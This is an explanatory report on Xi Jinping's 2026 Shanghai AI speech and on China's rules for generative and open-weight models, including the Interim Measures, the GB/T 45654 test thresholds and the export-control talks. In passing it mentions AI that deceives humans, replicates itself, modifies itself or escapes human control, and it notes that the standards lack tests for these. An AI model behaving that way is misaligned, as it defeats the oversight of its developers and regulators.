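# Xi Jinping's 2026 World AI Conference speech and China's rules for frontier and open-source AI models

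## The speech, the Trivium reading and who regulates AI in China

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping, China's president and the head of its Communist Party, gave the keynote address at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the country's biggest AI event of the year. It was the first time he had attended the conference in person. The president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand and the secretary-general of the United Nations also spoke at the opening, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies discussed Xi's earlier speeches on AI in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of short expert commentaries on the event. She pointed out that the richest of them came from study sessions of the Politburo, the Party's leadership body, and that outsiders saw only summaries. The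 full Shanghai address is public in Chinese and in an official English translation.

Eight days later Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, published a short reading of the speech, *Regulating open source* (2026). She called the speech an exercise in "balancing development and security", in which Xi gave AI development his full support and indicated that regulation was moving up Beijing's list of priorities.

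Development and security were both official policy long before 2026, so the phrase alone does not tell developers what rules will apply to China's most capable models or how freely they may publish them. The uncertainty is greatest over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese companies have published many of their strongest models in this form. Nine days before the speech, Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported warnings from policy analysts that a regulatory shift might be imminent. A month after the speech, Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government embraces open models and puts equal emphasis on control, but has yet to decide how to balance the two.

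### Hosted models and downloaded ones

Training a language model produces a large set of numbers, the model's weights, which determine how it responds. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through a website or a programming interface, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their leading models. It can also post them online, as the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot do. Chinese texts and most press reports call such models "open source", although the term strictly covers more than the weights.

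A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log a request for help breaking into a hospital's computer network, refuse it and close the user's account. If many users find a way round the refusal, the developer can change the model or take it offline. If a user instead downloads the weights and runs them on rented machines, the developer cannot see the requests or cut off access, and the user can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Deleting the original download page does not remove the copies other people already have. Hall argues in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the growing popularity of Chinese models exposes the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer.

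Regulators can order a company to suspend a hosted service after something goes wrong, but they cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Any effective control over open weights therefore has to come before publication, through testing, a permit, or a decision to offer the model as a hosted service first.

Few individuals can run the largest models at home. Webster notes that the most capable ones can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. A company that uses a published model to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public is subject to the rules for hosted services. Regulators therefore lose control mainly over private users with enough hardware and over everyone outside China.

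### Trivium China and the force of a leader's speech

Trivium China sells analysis of Chinese policy. Trey McArver co-founded the firm in 2017, and it advises multinational companies and international investors, according to the China-Britain Business Council's profile *Trey McArver*. The firm advertises a 40-person team and counts public-sector decision-makers among its clients. According to Trivium China's *Our process*, its analysts go through hundreds of Chinese-language laws, policies, articles and reports every weekday. Such clients want to know which rule is coming next, so Schaefer's note is as much a forecast as an interpretation.

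A speech by Xi has no legal force, so companies cannot breach it and courts cannot apply it. Its influence comes through the officials who answer to him. Some instructions from China's top leadership explicitly forbid or endorse something, while others are deliberately vague so that ministries and local governments can experiment. The Shanghai speech is of the vague kind on domestic regulation. It sets no thresholds or deadlines and names no agencies.

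Even so, officials study the wording. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, explains that people across the system use Xi's words to advance their own goals, and that citing something he said directly helps in anything from a regulatory fight to a major grant application. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who attended the conference, wrote in the DigiChina collection that companies will interpret the careful language officials used there and may benefit from following it.

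The industry ministry took up the speech within days. Its minister, Li Lecheng, chaired a meeting in Chengdu of digital and AI ministers from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group (APEC). At the press conference, which China Electronics News (2026) reported on 28 July, Li listed Xi's four main points and repeated his phrase "inherent and secondary risks", meaning flaws in a model itself and harms that follow from its use. Li also announced that APEC ministers had highlighted open source at ministerial level for the first time. The ministry could thus draw on the speech to support both caution and openness.

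Wording also passes from expert documents into Xi's speeches. As far as Sheehan can tell, the formula that AI must always remain under human control first appeared in a 2021 set of ethical norms written by an expert committee of the science ministry. It appeared in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and he used it again in Shanghai. An expert who gets a phrase into an early document may later be able to cite Xi for it. But many of these phrases remain open to interpretation, as Sheehan stresses, so a ministry's quotation of Xi is better evidence of what the ministry wants than of what Xi meant.

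### Regulators and their instruments

China has no dedicated AI law and divides the regulation of AI among several bodies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also supervises online content, leads rulemaking and enforcement, according to *AI laws and regulation in China*, a guide from the international law firm CMS. The CAC belongs to a class of offices that are supposed only to assist the premier, but NPC Observer (2023), a website that follows China's legislature, notes that the CAC has become a regulatory agency with the authority to issue and enforce rules.

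The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) focuses on AI industry growth, technical standards and industrial uses. The Ministry of Science and Technology oversees ethical guidelines, and the State Administration for Market Regulation handles national standardisation for AI products. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes AI safety standards and frameworks under the CAC's guidance.

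The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) is involved in AI because it administers export controls. Model weights posted for anyone to download are immediately available abroad, which gives an export regulator a possible reason to intervene. Trivium China reported in its July note that MOFCOM was leading consultations with Chinese AI and chip firms on tighter export controls over advanced technologies.

MIIT mainly promotes growth, while much of the CAC's work is control, so the balance between development and security in a given document depends partly on which of them drafts it. The city of Shanghai runs the World AI Conference, and the foreign ministry handles its international side. The CAC has long had its own conference, the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Sheehan believes that rivalry between these bodies affects how different ministries engage with the Shanghai event.

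These bodies' documents also differ in legal force. The National People's Congress (NPC) and its Standing Committee pass laws. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues regulations, which rank below laws. Ministries and agencies issue departmental rules (部门规章), which rank below both. Departmental rules bind companies, but the State Council may review them. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) describes the March 2023 amendments to the Legislation Law, which governs lawmaking. The Standing Committee must now give priority to legislation in "emerging" fields, which include AI, and in an emergency it may pass a bill after a single review. The legislature could therefore move quickly on AI if the leadership wanted it to.

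| Instrument | Who issues it | Does it bind companies? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Yes | Cybersecurity Law |
| Departmental rule | CAC or a ministry, often several together | Yes | Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) |
| National standard | National standards authorities; TC260 drafts those on cybersecurity | Only where the standard is mandatory | GB/T 45654—2025, basic security requirements for generative AI services |
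| Guidance | Various bodies, including TC260 | No | AI Safety Governance Framework |

Standards marked "GB" are mandatory, while those marked "GB/T" are recommended and in principle impose no obligation. CMS advises, however, that recommended standards indicate where regulation is heading and that companies commonly use them as a reference for compliance. A developer that needs the CAC to accept its paperwork has good reason to meet them.

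China's main binding regulation on generative AI is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a departmental rule. The CAC and six other bodies issued it jointly; MOFCOM was not among them. The Interim Measures apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Officials may inspect a provider's training data and algorithms, and may order it to suspend the service if it refuses to correct a violation.

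All of these powers apply only to services. The same text exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Read literally, the Interim Measures would treat a laboratory that posted weights for download but ran no chatbot of its own as a borderline case, or would not cover it at all. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in the DigiChina collection that China emphasises the safety of applications and imposes only modest requirements on the foundation models beneath them.

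Beijing does not need a published rule to act, however. Webster has no doubt that the government can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means". He concludes that officials did not regard the open distribution of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, since the government allowed their release. The inference is reasonable, but it does not show what officials would do about a stronger model.

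### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word for the second half of Trivium's phrase is *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against attackers. Chinese usually relies on context to distinguish the two, so national *anquan* means national security and *anquan* in production means workplace safety.

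Translators therefore have to choose, and their choices can change the meaning. In the official bilingual text of *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), Xi asks how to guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions, and the English version translates the word as "security". He later says that China always gives equal weight to development and *anquan*, but in the English version China lays "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which no longer presents development as an equal goal. Someone reading only the English would think Xi had leaned further towards control than he did. Sheehan's annotation also misinterprets this phrase as equal emphasis on safety and security, although its first term, 发展, means development.

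The same ambiguity appears in the rules. TC260's AI "Safety" Governance Framework and the "security" assessment in the Interim Measures both have *anquan* in their Chinese names. A service requires the assessment if it could sway opinion or mobilise people, regardless of its model's skill at hacking. Sheehan gives a similar warning about the "emergency response" systems Xi called for, because China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mainly with content risks and gave some space to data, cybersecurity and tampering with models. An official who promises more *anquan* may mean protection against forbidden content, leaked data, cyberattacks or a system that escapes human control, and each would call for a different test before a model's release.

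## 2014 to 2025: how "development and security" became AI regulation

Xi's "development and security" formula began as a doctrine about state security. On 15 April 2014 he addressed the first meeting of the National Security Commission, a new body meant to centralise security policy. The official English summary of the speech, Xi's *A Holistic View of National Security* (2021), lists eleven fields of security, including political, military, ecological, nuclear, information and technology, but does not mention AI.

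In Webster's translation, Xi said that "development is the foundation of security, and security is a precondition of development". A country needs wealth to pay for its defence and order to become wealthy. Xi gave the example of a rich country that can build a strong army, which can then protect the country. Over decades the two goals may well support each other, but the formula is of little use to an official who has to decide on a single AI model this month, because the same model can win customers abroad and help hackers.

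In 2014, Xi told the Party to make national security its top priority to secure its leadership role, and he called political security the fundamental task. When Chinese regulators wrote rules for generative AI in 2023, they put subversion of the state first in their list of forbidden output.

The formula took years to reach the main planning documents. Article 3 of the 2016 Cybersecurity Law has a narrower version, which commits the state to give equal stress to cybersecurity and "informatization", the spread of digital technology through the economy and society (DigiChina, *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China (Effective June 1, 2017)*). According to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Integrating Development and Security*, the Party took up Xi's new phrases slowly during his first term and faster from 2018. In October 2020, the Party's Central Committee included the coordination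 of development and security in the guiding principles for a five-year plan for the first time (China Daily, 2023). The plan, published in 2021, gave the idea its own section. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, any ministry that wanted to regulate AI already had a principle to start from.

### Open source in the 2017 AI plan

AI policy had meanwhile adopted its own version of the balance between development and security. In July 2017 the State Council published the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which aims to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Under the plan, in DigiChina's 2017 translation, officials must coordinate "encouraging development and reasonable regulation" and keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.

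One of the plan's four basic principles is titled "Open-Source and Open". Under it, the drafters promoted open-source sharing and joint innovation among universities, companies and research institutes, and wanted civilian and military researchers to exchange results. None of this concerned the weights of language models. As Webster points out, Google researchers had only just published the paper that led to today's models, and the drafters could not have foreseen its effects.

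Xi used the phrase again in Shanghai in 2026. By then it also covered open weights, though Webster stresses that it still has a broader meaning. The slogan is nine years old and was originally about sharing research, so it is weak evidence that the leadership will accept every future release of a powerful model.

The plan also called for China to have its first AI laws and regulations by 2025, along with the ability to assess and control AI security and a core AI industry worth more than 400 billion yuan. More comprehensive laws were to follow by 2030. By the end of 2025, China had departmental rules and technical standards for AI, but no general AI law.

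### The April 2023 draft and the July text

On 11 April 2023, less than five months after the launch of ChatGPT, the CAC published draft rules for generative AI and invited comments. It issued the final Interim Measures in July. The co-signatories included the science and industry ministries and the state planning agency (the National Development and Reform Commission), all of which have reasons to want a large AI industry. Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, call the Measures China's first binding regulation on generative AI.

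The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *China* (2023), found the final measures on generative AI services more balanced than the draft, which would have extensively restricted development and use. Comparing the final text with the draft (DigiChina, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, 2023) supports that judgement.

| Subject | April draft | July final text |
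|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Output must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Before any service to the public | Only for services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
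| Users' identity | Users must give their real identity | No such article; providers sign an agreement with registered users |
| Forbidden output | Providers filter it and prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Providers stop it, correct the model without a fixed deadline and report to the authorities |
| Users who break the law | Providers suspend or end the service | Providers choose from a range of steps, starting with warnings, and report to the authorities |
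| Fines under the rules themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases that no other law covers | None; officials can warn, order corrections and suspend the service |

The draft's accuracy rule would have caused developers the most trouble, because language models sometimes invent facts and no developer could have guaranteed that every answer was true. A strict regulator could have used it to shut down any chatbot in the country. Under the final text, a provider can comply by showing that it has taken serious steps to reduce errors. The same reasoning applies to training data, since nobody can verify every sentence in billions of web pages.

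The CAC mostly relaxed duties that the technology could not meet, and gave up much less control over political content. Both the draft and the final text require providers to respect core socialist values (the Party's official list of social and political ideals) and prohibit subversion, separatism, terrorism and ethnic hatred. The final text drops the draft's catch-all ban on content that may upset economic or social order, but it still forbids output that undermines social stability. It also still holds providers responsible for content as its producers. Unlike the draft, it requires them to report illegal output to the authorities.

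The narrower rule on security assessments may also bring less relief than it seems to. A chatbot open to everyone can plausibly influence public opinion, so its provider will probably still have to file.

The formula appears in Article 3 of the final text, where the Chinese central government commits to "equal emphasis on development and security" and to "tolerant and cautious" management. The draft had no such sentence. *Full steam ahead*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes another addition, a new section on support for innovation that encourages Chinese work on algorithms and chips, public platforms for training data and the shared use of computing power. Companies cannot sue for this support, but ministries that favour growth can cite these articles when they argue with the CAC.

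The final July text also made clear that the rules exempt work, including research, that is not offered to the mainland public. In DigiChina's translation, the draft applied to the research, development and use of generative AI products as well as to public services. The Chinese sentence can also be read more narrowly, as covering research only when it serves a public product.

The Interim Measures give no reason for this exclusion. One likely reason is that most of the duties concern what users see, and a model inside a laboratory has no public users. Economic policy probably mattered too. Chinese developers were trying to catch up with OpenAI, the economy was recovering slowly from the pandemic, and the authorities had signalled the end of a years-long crackdown on technology companies. Filing every experimental model would have slowed developers down. However, the exclusion also lets a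 company train a very powerful model and use it internally without an assessment under these rules, which is a large gap for anyone worried about dangerous capabilities.

### What a provider must do before a public launch

The Interim Measures require a security assessment of any service that could sway opinion, but they do not describe the tests.

TC260 supplied them in a technical document of February 2024, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Under it, providers assess their own services and submit the report when they file. A national standard based on the document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The English version, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), lists among the standard's drafters several companies that have to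 pass the test: DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax.

The provider starts with the training data, taking a random sample from each source, such as a website or an open dataset. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not collect data from that source. The term covers 29 risks in four groups: violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial violations such as theft of trade secrets, and violations of other people's rights. After collecting the data, the provider samples it again and applies the same limit, then filters all of it and checks what remains. The provider also has to respect copyright and obtain consent for personal information.

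Next, the provider prepares its test materials, which must include a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. The questions cover the 29 risks above and two more for sensitive services such as medical or financial advice: gross inaccuracy and answers that fail to help the user. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks under socialist values and discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the other 14.

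The provider also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A model that refuses to discuss anything political would therefore fail, so developers have to teach models acceptable answers.

Finally, testers draw questions at random and judge the answers, once by hand and once with software. The standard has the following pass marks.

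| What the tester checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Random sample, no fixed size | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, with software | 10% of each type of data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
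| Model answers, with software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Only the 5% limit for data sources and the 90% threshold for answers are in the standard's main requirements. The other figures come from an appendix of reference methods.

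The 90% mark is an average over very different risks, so a model can pass while failing badly on one of them. Suppose a provider's bank has 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 50 on ethnic hatred. A random draw of 1,000 questions would contain about 25 of these. If the model answered all 25 unacceptably and every other question acceptably, it would still score 97.5%. The provider also writes the questions, so it has some influence over how hard the test is. Regulators and outside evaluators can use the same methods to check the results.

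After launch, the provider must monitor what users enter, handle complaints and suspend service to users who repeatedly enter forbidden material. It must also assess the model again after every important update. CSET's editors think it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### Dangerous capabilities and published weights

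The 31 risks are mostly kinds of bad content that a tester can judge from an answer, such as an insult to an ethnic group or someone's private data. The standard has no test for whether a model can break into computer networks, help someone make a biological weapon, deceive its testers or copy itself to another machine. An answer with instructions for a bomb might count as promoting terrorism, but a tester would learn little from it about what an expert could do with the model.

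TC260 had raised these dangers in the 2024 document, which CSET also translated. It told providers to be cautious with AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and warned of malware and of biological and chemical weapons. TC260 attached no test to the warning, and the 2025 standard does not repeat it. The committee may have decided that such risks belonged in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which first appeared in September 2024. If so, it moved them from the document that companies use for filing to one with no filing procedure.

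The standard does not cover the publication of weights either. It defines a service provider as an organisation or individual that offers generative AI through interactive or programming interfaces. The section on models that run on a user's own device comes closest. It requires the provider to activate the service through official channels, install a filter and a log, and send security updates whenever the device is online. A phone manufacturer can meet these requirements because it controls the software on its phones, but a developer that posts weights for download does not control the software on the devices that run them.

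The 2024 document controlled open models indirectly by requiring a provider that built its service on another company's foundation model to choose one already on file with the authorities. Developers of open models therefore had a commercial reason to file, since Chinese services could not otherwise build on their work. The 2025 standard also omits this clause.

The content tests still affect open models, because the 90% mark applies to the model's own output before any separate filter removes bad answers. A developer has to train the required behaviour into the model, and if it publishes the same version, the published weights will include that behaviour. Webster observes that Chinese models have some political discipline built in at release, which is one of his reasons for doubting that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to restrict open weights. His other reasons are the cost of the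 hardware and the close surveillance of China's internet.

Company practice reflects these priorities. In April 2025 Alibaba and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which is listed first among the standard's drafting organisations, published a report on the safety of language models. Alibaba described libraries of pre-approved answers to common questions and a screening system for the rest. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, found that Alibaba's work mostly served compliance with Chinese rules and that the report did not discuss catastrophic risks. Alibaba and the institute also argued that licences for open models may need stricter limits on use than those for ordinary open-source software.

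### Risk frameworks and the April 2025 Politburo session

While the CAC built up its filing system, Xi promoted the formula abroad. In October 2023 he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles addressed to all governments. It calls for equal emphasis on development and security and for testing based on a system's level of risk. It also encourages countries to share AI knowledge and open-source technology. The initiative is not binding, but Chinese agencies have since cited it as the basis for their own work.

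For example, the CAC presented TC260's Framework 1.0 of 9 September 2024 as a way to implement the initiative. The Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the framework's three groups of risks. Inherent risks come from the technology, such as biased training data or answers that nobody can explain. Application risks come from its use and include deepfakes and help with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Derivative risks are wider effects on society, from lost jobs to an AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control. By late 2024, official guidance thus covered dangers that were missing from the filing tests.

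Framework 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. By then developers were turning language models into agents, and small open-source models had made the technology available to many more people. The new version has more than 30 measures for different stages of a system's life. During development, for instance, a company should make sure it can return to an earlier version of a model. Other measures cover emergency shutdown and the security of open-source components. Geopolitechs compares the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual.

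Companies could ignore the framework without breaking the law. According to Geopolitechs, the CAC did not rush to issue new binding rules after 2023 and instead used yearly updates to the framework to keep its influence. The CAC published a third version in September 2026.

The strongest sign that binding rules might follow was a Politburo study session on AI on 25 April 2025, its first on the subject since 2018. According to the official summary, translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges". He called for faster work on laws and regulations and for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Most of his remarks, however, concerned development: advanced chips, basic software, research, education and the use of AI in industry.

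Specialists disagreed about how much had changed. In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace read Xi's remarks as his most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far and expected regulation soon. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI were more cautious, noting that existing rules focused on political content, privacy and bias, and that Xi had named no specific technology or danger. They thought he had amplified China's existing position on safety without redirecting it. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how closely the summary resembled earlier Party statements. The guest lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was an expert in computer vision and pattern recognition, which suggests that frontier language models were not the main subject.

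Events over the following months supported the more careful reading. The authorities published Framework 2.0 and amended the Cybersecurity Law, but by the end of 2025 they had not introduced a binding test for the dangers that most worry safety researchers.

### Labels, the Cybersecurity Law and scholars' draft laws

Regulators moved faster on labelling AI-generated content. Both versions of the 2023 rules had already required providers to label images and video under earlier CAC provisions. In March 2025 the CAC and three other bodies adopted separate labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September. The accompanying standard, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory, unlike GB/T 45654-2025. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, which publishes a guide to these standards, it specifies the format of visible labels and the hidden information required in files. Labels help viewers and platforms recognise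 content from services that follow the rules. They are less useful for content from open models, because someone who runs downloaded weights can leave the label out.

The legislature's Standing Committee adopted amendments to the Cybersecurity Law on October 28, 2025, according to LexisNexis' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2025)* (2025). In CSET's translation, the new Article 3 requires cybersecurity work to include "overall planning for development and security". The amendment added Xi's general formula to a law that in 2016 had contained only the narrower pair of cybersecurity and informatization.

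The amendments also added an article on AI, which commits the state to support research, algorithms, training data and computing power, to improve ethical norms, and to strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. This gave AI regulation a stronger legal basis than a departmental rule can provide, but the article only states policy and contains no test that a company must pass before it releases a model.

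In 2023, the State Council put the preparation of a draft general AI law on its legislative plan, Morrison Foerster reported. Meanwhile, scholars wrote their own drafts. A group led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, published a Model Law in August 2023 and revised it in April 2024 and March 2025. The third version keeps licensing for high-risk applications and adds protection for whistleblowers.

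The Model Law favours open source. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, version 3.0 defines open-source AI and allows developers to train open-source models on copyrighted material from the internet unless the creators opt out. If the legislature adopted this clause, companies that published their models would have easier access to training data. The Model Law is influential among experts, according to the newsletter, but it is not a government draft.

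## January to mid-July 2026: why people expected limits on open models

Xi gave two speeches in January 2026 that touched on the dangers of new technology. On 20 January he opened a seminar at the Central Party School for provincial and ministerial leaders on the Party's plans for the next five years. On 30 January he chaired a Politburo study session on "future industries", where he warned of technology getting out of control. He did not mention open models in either speech.

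At the Party School Xi called AI "epoch-making" and compared it to the industrial revolution, according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026), which relied on a South China Morning Post report. The Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published the official text on 30 April as Xi's *在省部级主要领导干部学习贯彻党的二十届四中全会精神专题研讨班上的讲话* (2026), and the word "epoch-making" does not appear in it. In that text, Xi gave two examples of changes that officials have to watch, AI and China's shrinking population. He said AI had helped development in many ways but had also brought "some latent hazards" (潜在隐患), so officials should use the opportunity and strengthen governance. He also told them not to rush into new industries all at once, but that was a warning about wasted money.

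At first, the public had only the state news agency's summary of the Politburo speech, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026). In it, Xi asks officials to balance development and security and to guard against "related risks", without naming any. *Qiushi* published the full speech at the end of May as Xi's *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (2026). In that version, he names the risks as technology out of control (技术失控), breakdowns in ethics and the misuse of data. He also repeats his April 2025 call for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

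Xi was talking about future industries in general. His main examples were quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, robots and other machines with AI, and 6G mobile networks, but not language models. A New York Times article from early February, which The Star in Malaysia ran as *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), cites state media for a stronger warning by Xi that China must not let AI "spiral out of control". Neither of the speeches in *Qiushi* contains such a sentence about AI. The journal's editors may have cut it, or reporters may have applied a general warning to AI. The published texts better fit Arcesati's account in the DigiChina collection, which treats Xi's January remarks as a warning about future technologies and his July remarks as his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI.

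### Mythos and GLM-5.2

In April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software on its own. Shen reported that Anthropic offered it only to selected American organisations, amid warnings that its reasoning abilities could also make biological weapons easier to develop.

In June the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Mythos and a related model, Fable. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times. Washington lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards. In early July Mythos was still available only to some "trusted" American organisations.

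Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese officials were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit flaws in software and that Washington might use it against China. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the cybersecurity firm 360, argued publicly that China needed a Mythos of its own. He had a commercial interest in saying so because 360 sells to the government, but state media voiced similar fears.

If a Chinese developer built a model comparable to Mythos, Beijing would face the same problem as Anthropic in deciding whom to trust with it. If the developer published the weights, criminals and foreign intelligence services could use the model against Chinese banks and power grids as easily as against American ones. Mark Witzke, who researches US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen that as open-weight models came closer to posing these risks, China might make the same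 calculation as the United States and might find them too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

The question became more urgent in June, when Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2. Z.ai gave the model to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June and published the full weights on 16 June, as the software developer Simon Willison recorded in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026). The model has 753 billion parameters, or individual weights, which take up about 1.51 terabytes at two bytes each. It uses only about 40 billion of them at each step, which reduces the computation needed, but the operator still has to store them all.

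*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put GLM-5.2 first among open models and third among all available models on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. According to Shen, no Chinese language model had reached the top three on leading benchmarks before. Users praised GLM-5.2 as the first Chinese open-weight model reliable enough for everyday programming. Its ranking showed that open Chinese models, which had long been many months behind closed American ones, were catching up, although a high place on a general index does not show that a model can break into computer networks as Mythos can.

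Z.ai released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the model if they keep the copyright notice. Z.ai described the terms as "no regional limits, technical access without borders", in a statement quoted by the research firm SemiAnalysis. During the same weeks, Chinese officials were meeting companies about limits on foreign access.

The other model in this debate, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came too late to have started it, since its announcement coincided with the Shanghai conference in July. Samm Sacks wrote in the DigiChina collection that it "sparked a firestorm among U.S. policymakers", and a woman at the company's stand told her it was "the next DeepSeek moment". DigiChina's editors thought the release looked coordinated with the conference, though the only evidence for this is the timing. If it was coordinated, some officials were evidently happy to show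 off a powerful Chinese model while others discussed keeping such models within China.

### The talks on overseas access

On 7 July, Reuters cited three people familiar with the discussions as saying that officials had met leading technology companies over the previous month to discuss restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The companies included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and officials from the state planning agency also attended.

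Two people said that the participants discussed limits on both closed models and more open ones. Only one described the ideas of making the leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups. Two said that officials were still discussing the scope and might apply the limits only to future models. The Straits Times' text leaves open whether or when the restrictions would take effect, and Reuters could not find out how they would work. The two government bodies and the three companies did not respond to Reuters' questions.

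Limiting foreign access to open weights would soon mean banning their publication. A developer could refuse downloads from foreign addresses, but a single user in China could send the files abroad the same day, and the MIT licence would allow it. A ban would also take the model away from Chinese universities and small companies.

Some Chinese lawyers had already proposed a system that went this far. At a roundtable on open-source AI in May, participants suggested three tiers. Developers of basic open-source tools would make a simple filing, more advanced technologies would go through a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would be withheld from public release or kept within China. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. Reuters presented the proposal as a hint of what might come but had no evidence that MOFCOM had adopted it.

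The talks also followed other efforts to keep AI businesses and know-how in the country. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its US$2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. In early June the authorities tightened control over overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. According to Reuters' sources, they had also begun investigating whether Manus and other start-ups that moved abroad had broken export control laws.

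This history suggests that officials wanted to protect a technological lead, which is a different motive from fear of a dangerous model. Protecting a lead means keeping good models away from foreign competitors even if the models are harmless, whereas guarding against cyberattacks or biological weapons means testing models for those abilities and perhaps restricting access inside China too. Arcesati found it unclear whether the discussion of export controls came from worries about AI systems acting against their developers' intentions or about technology leaking abroad. The details in Reuters' account point mostly to leakage, since the commerce ministry was in charge and the agenda included theft and foreign money.

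### The cost of giving a model away

Chinese companies also had a commercial reason to stop publishing weights. Schaefer, writing in the DigiChina collection, gave two grounds for the speculation that they could not keep doing so much longer: the danger of releasing ever stronger models and the cost of training frontier models. Developers need more and more revenue to cover that cost, and a closed model is easier to charge for.

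GLM-5.2 shows why it is hard to recover the cost of training an open model. Z.ai charged US$1.40 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and US$4.40 per million it produced, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. But any cloud company could download the weights and sell the same model without paying Z.ai. That company would have to cover only its servers and staff, while Z.ai also had to recover the cost of training. If a training run cost US$100 million and the developer made a profit of US$1 on every million tokens, it would have to sell 100 trillion tokens to break even. Losing customers to cheaper hosts would delay that further.

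Z.ai had also taken on outside shareholders by listing in Hong Kong in January, at a valuation of more than US$6 billion, The Star reported. By June it was keeping some of its work closed. Willison noted that its recent model for images, GLM-5V-Turbo, was not open-weight. Alibaba and ByteDance also had both closed and open models.

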